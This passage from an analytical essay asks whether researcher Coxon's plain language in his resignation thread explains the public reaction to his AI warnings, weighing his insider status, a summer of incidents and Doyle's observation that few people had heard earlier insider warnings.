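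Coxon used words that anyone could understand, but he was also an insider who gave up money, and he spoke after a summer of incidents, so we can't tell from the record how much his wording mattered. To isolate its effect, we would need to compare him with a similar researcher who resigned in the same week and wrote in slang. People were also becoming uneasy about AI for other reasons, and Ball suggests that the thread may have been a final straw.

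Two days after the resignation, Doyle (2026) wrote in *Will AI kill us all?* that the biggest surprise was how few people had already known about the warnings. If he was right, the slang can't have put off most of the public, because they had never heard it. It could still have helped keep the earlier discussion among insiders.
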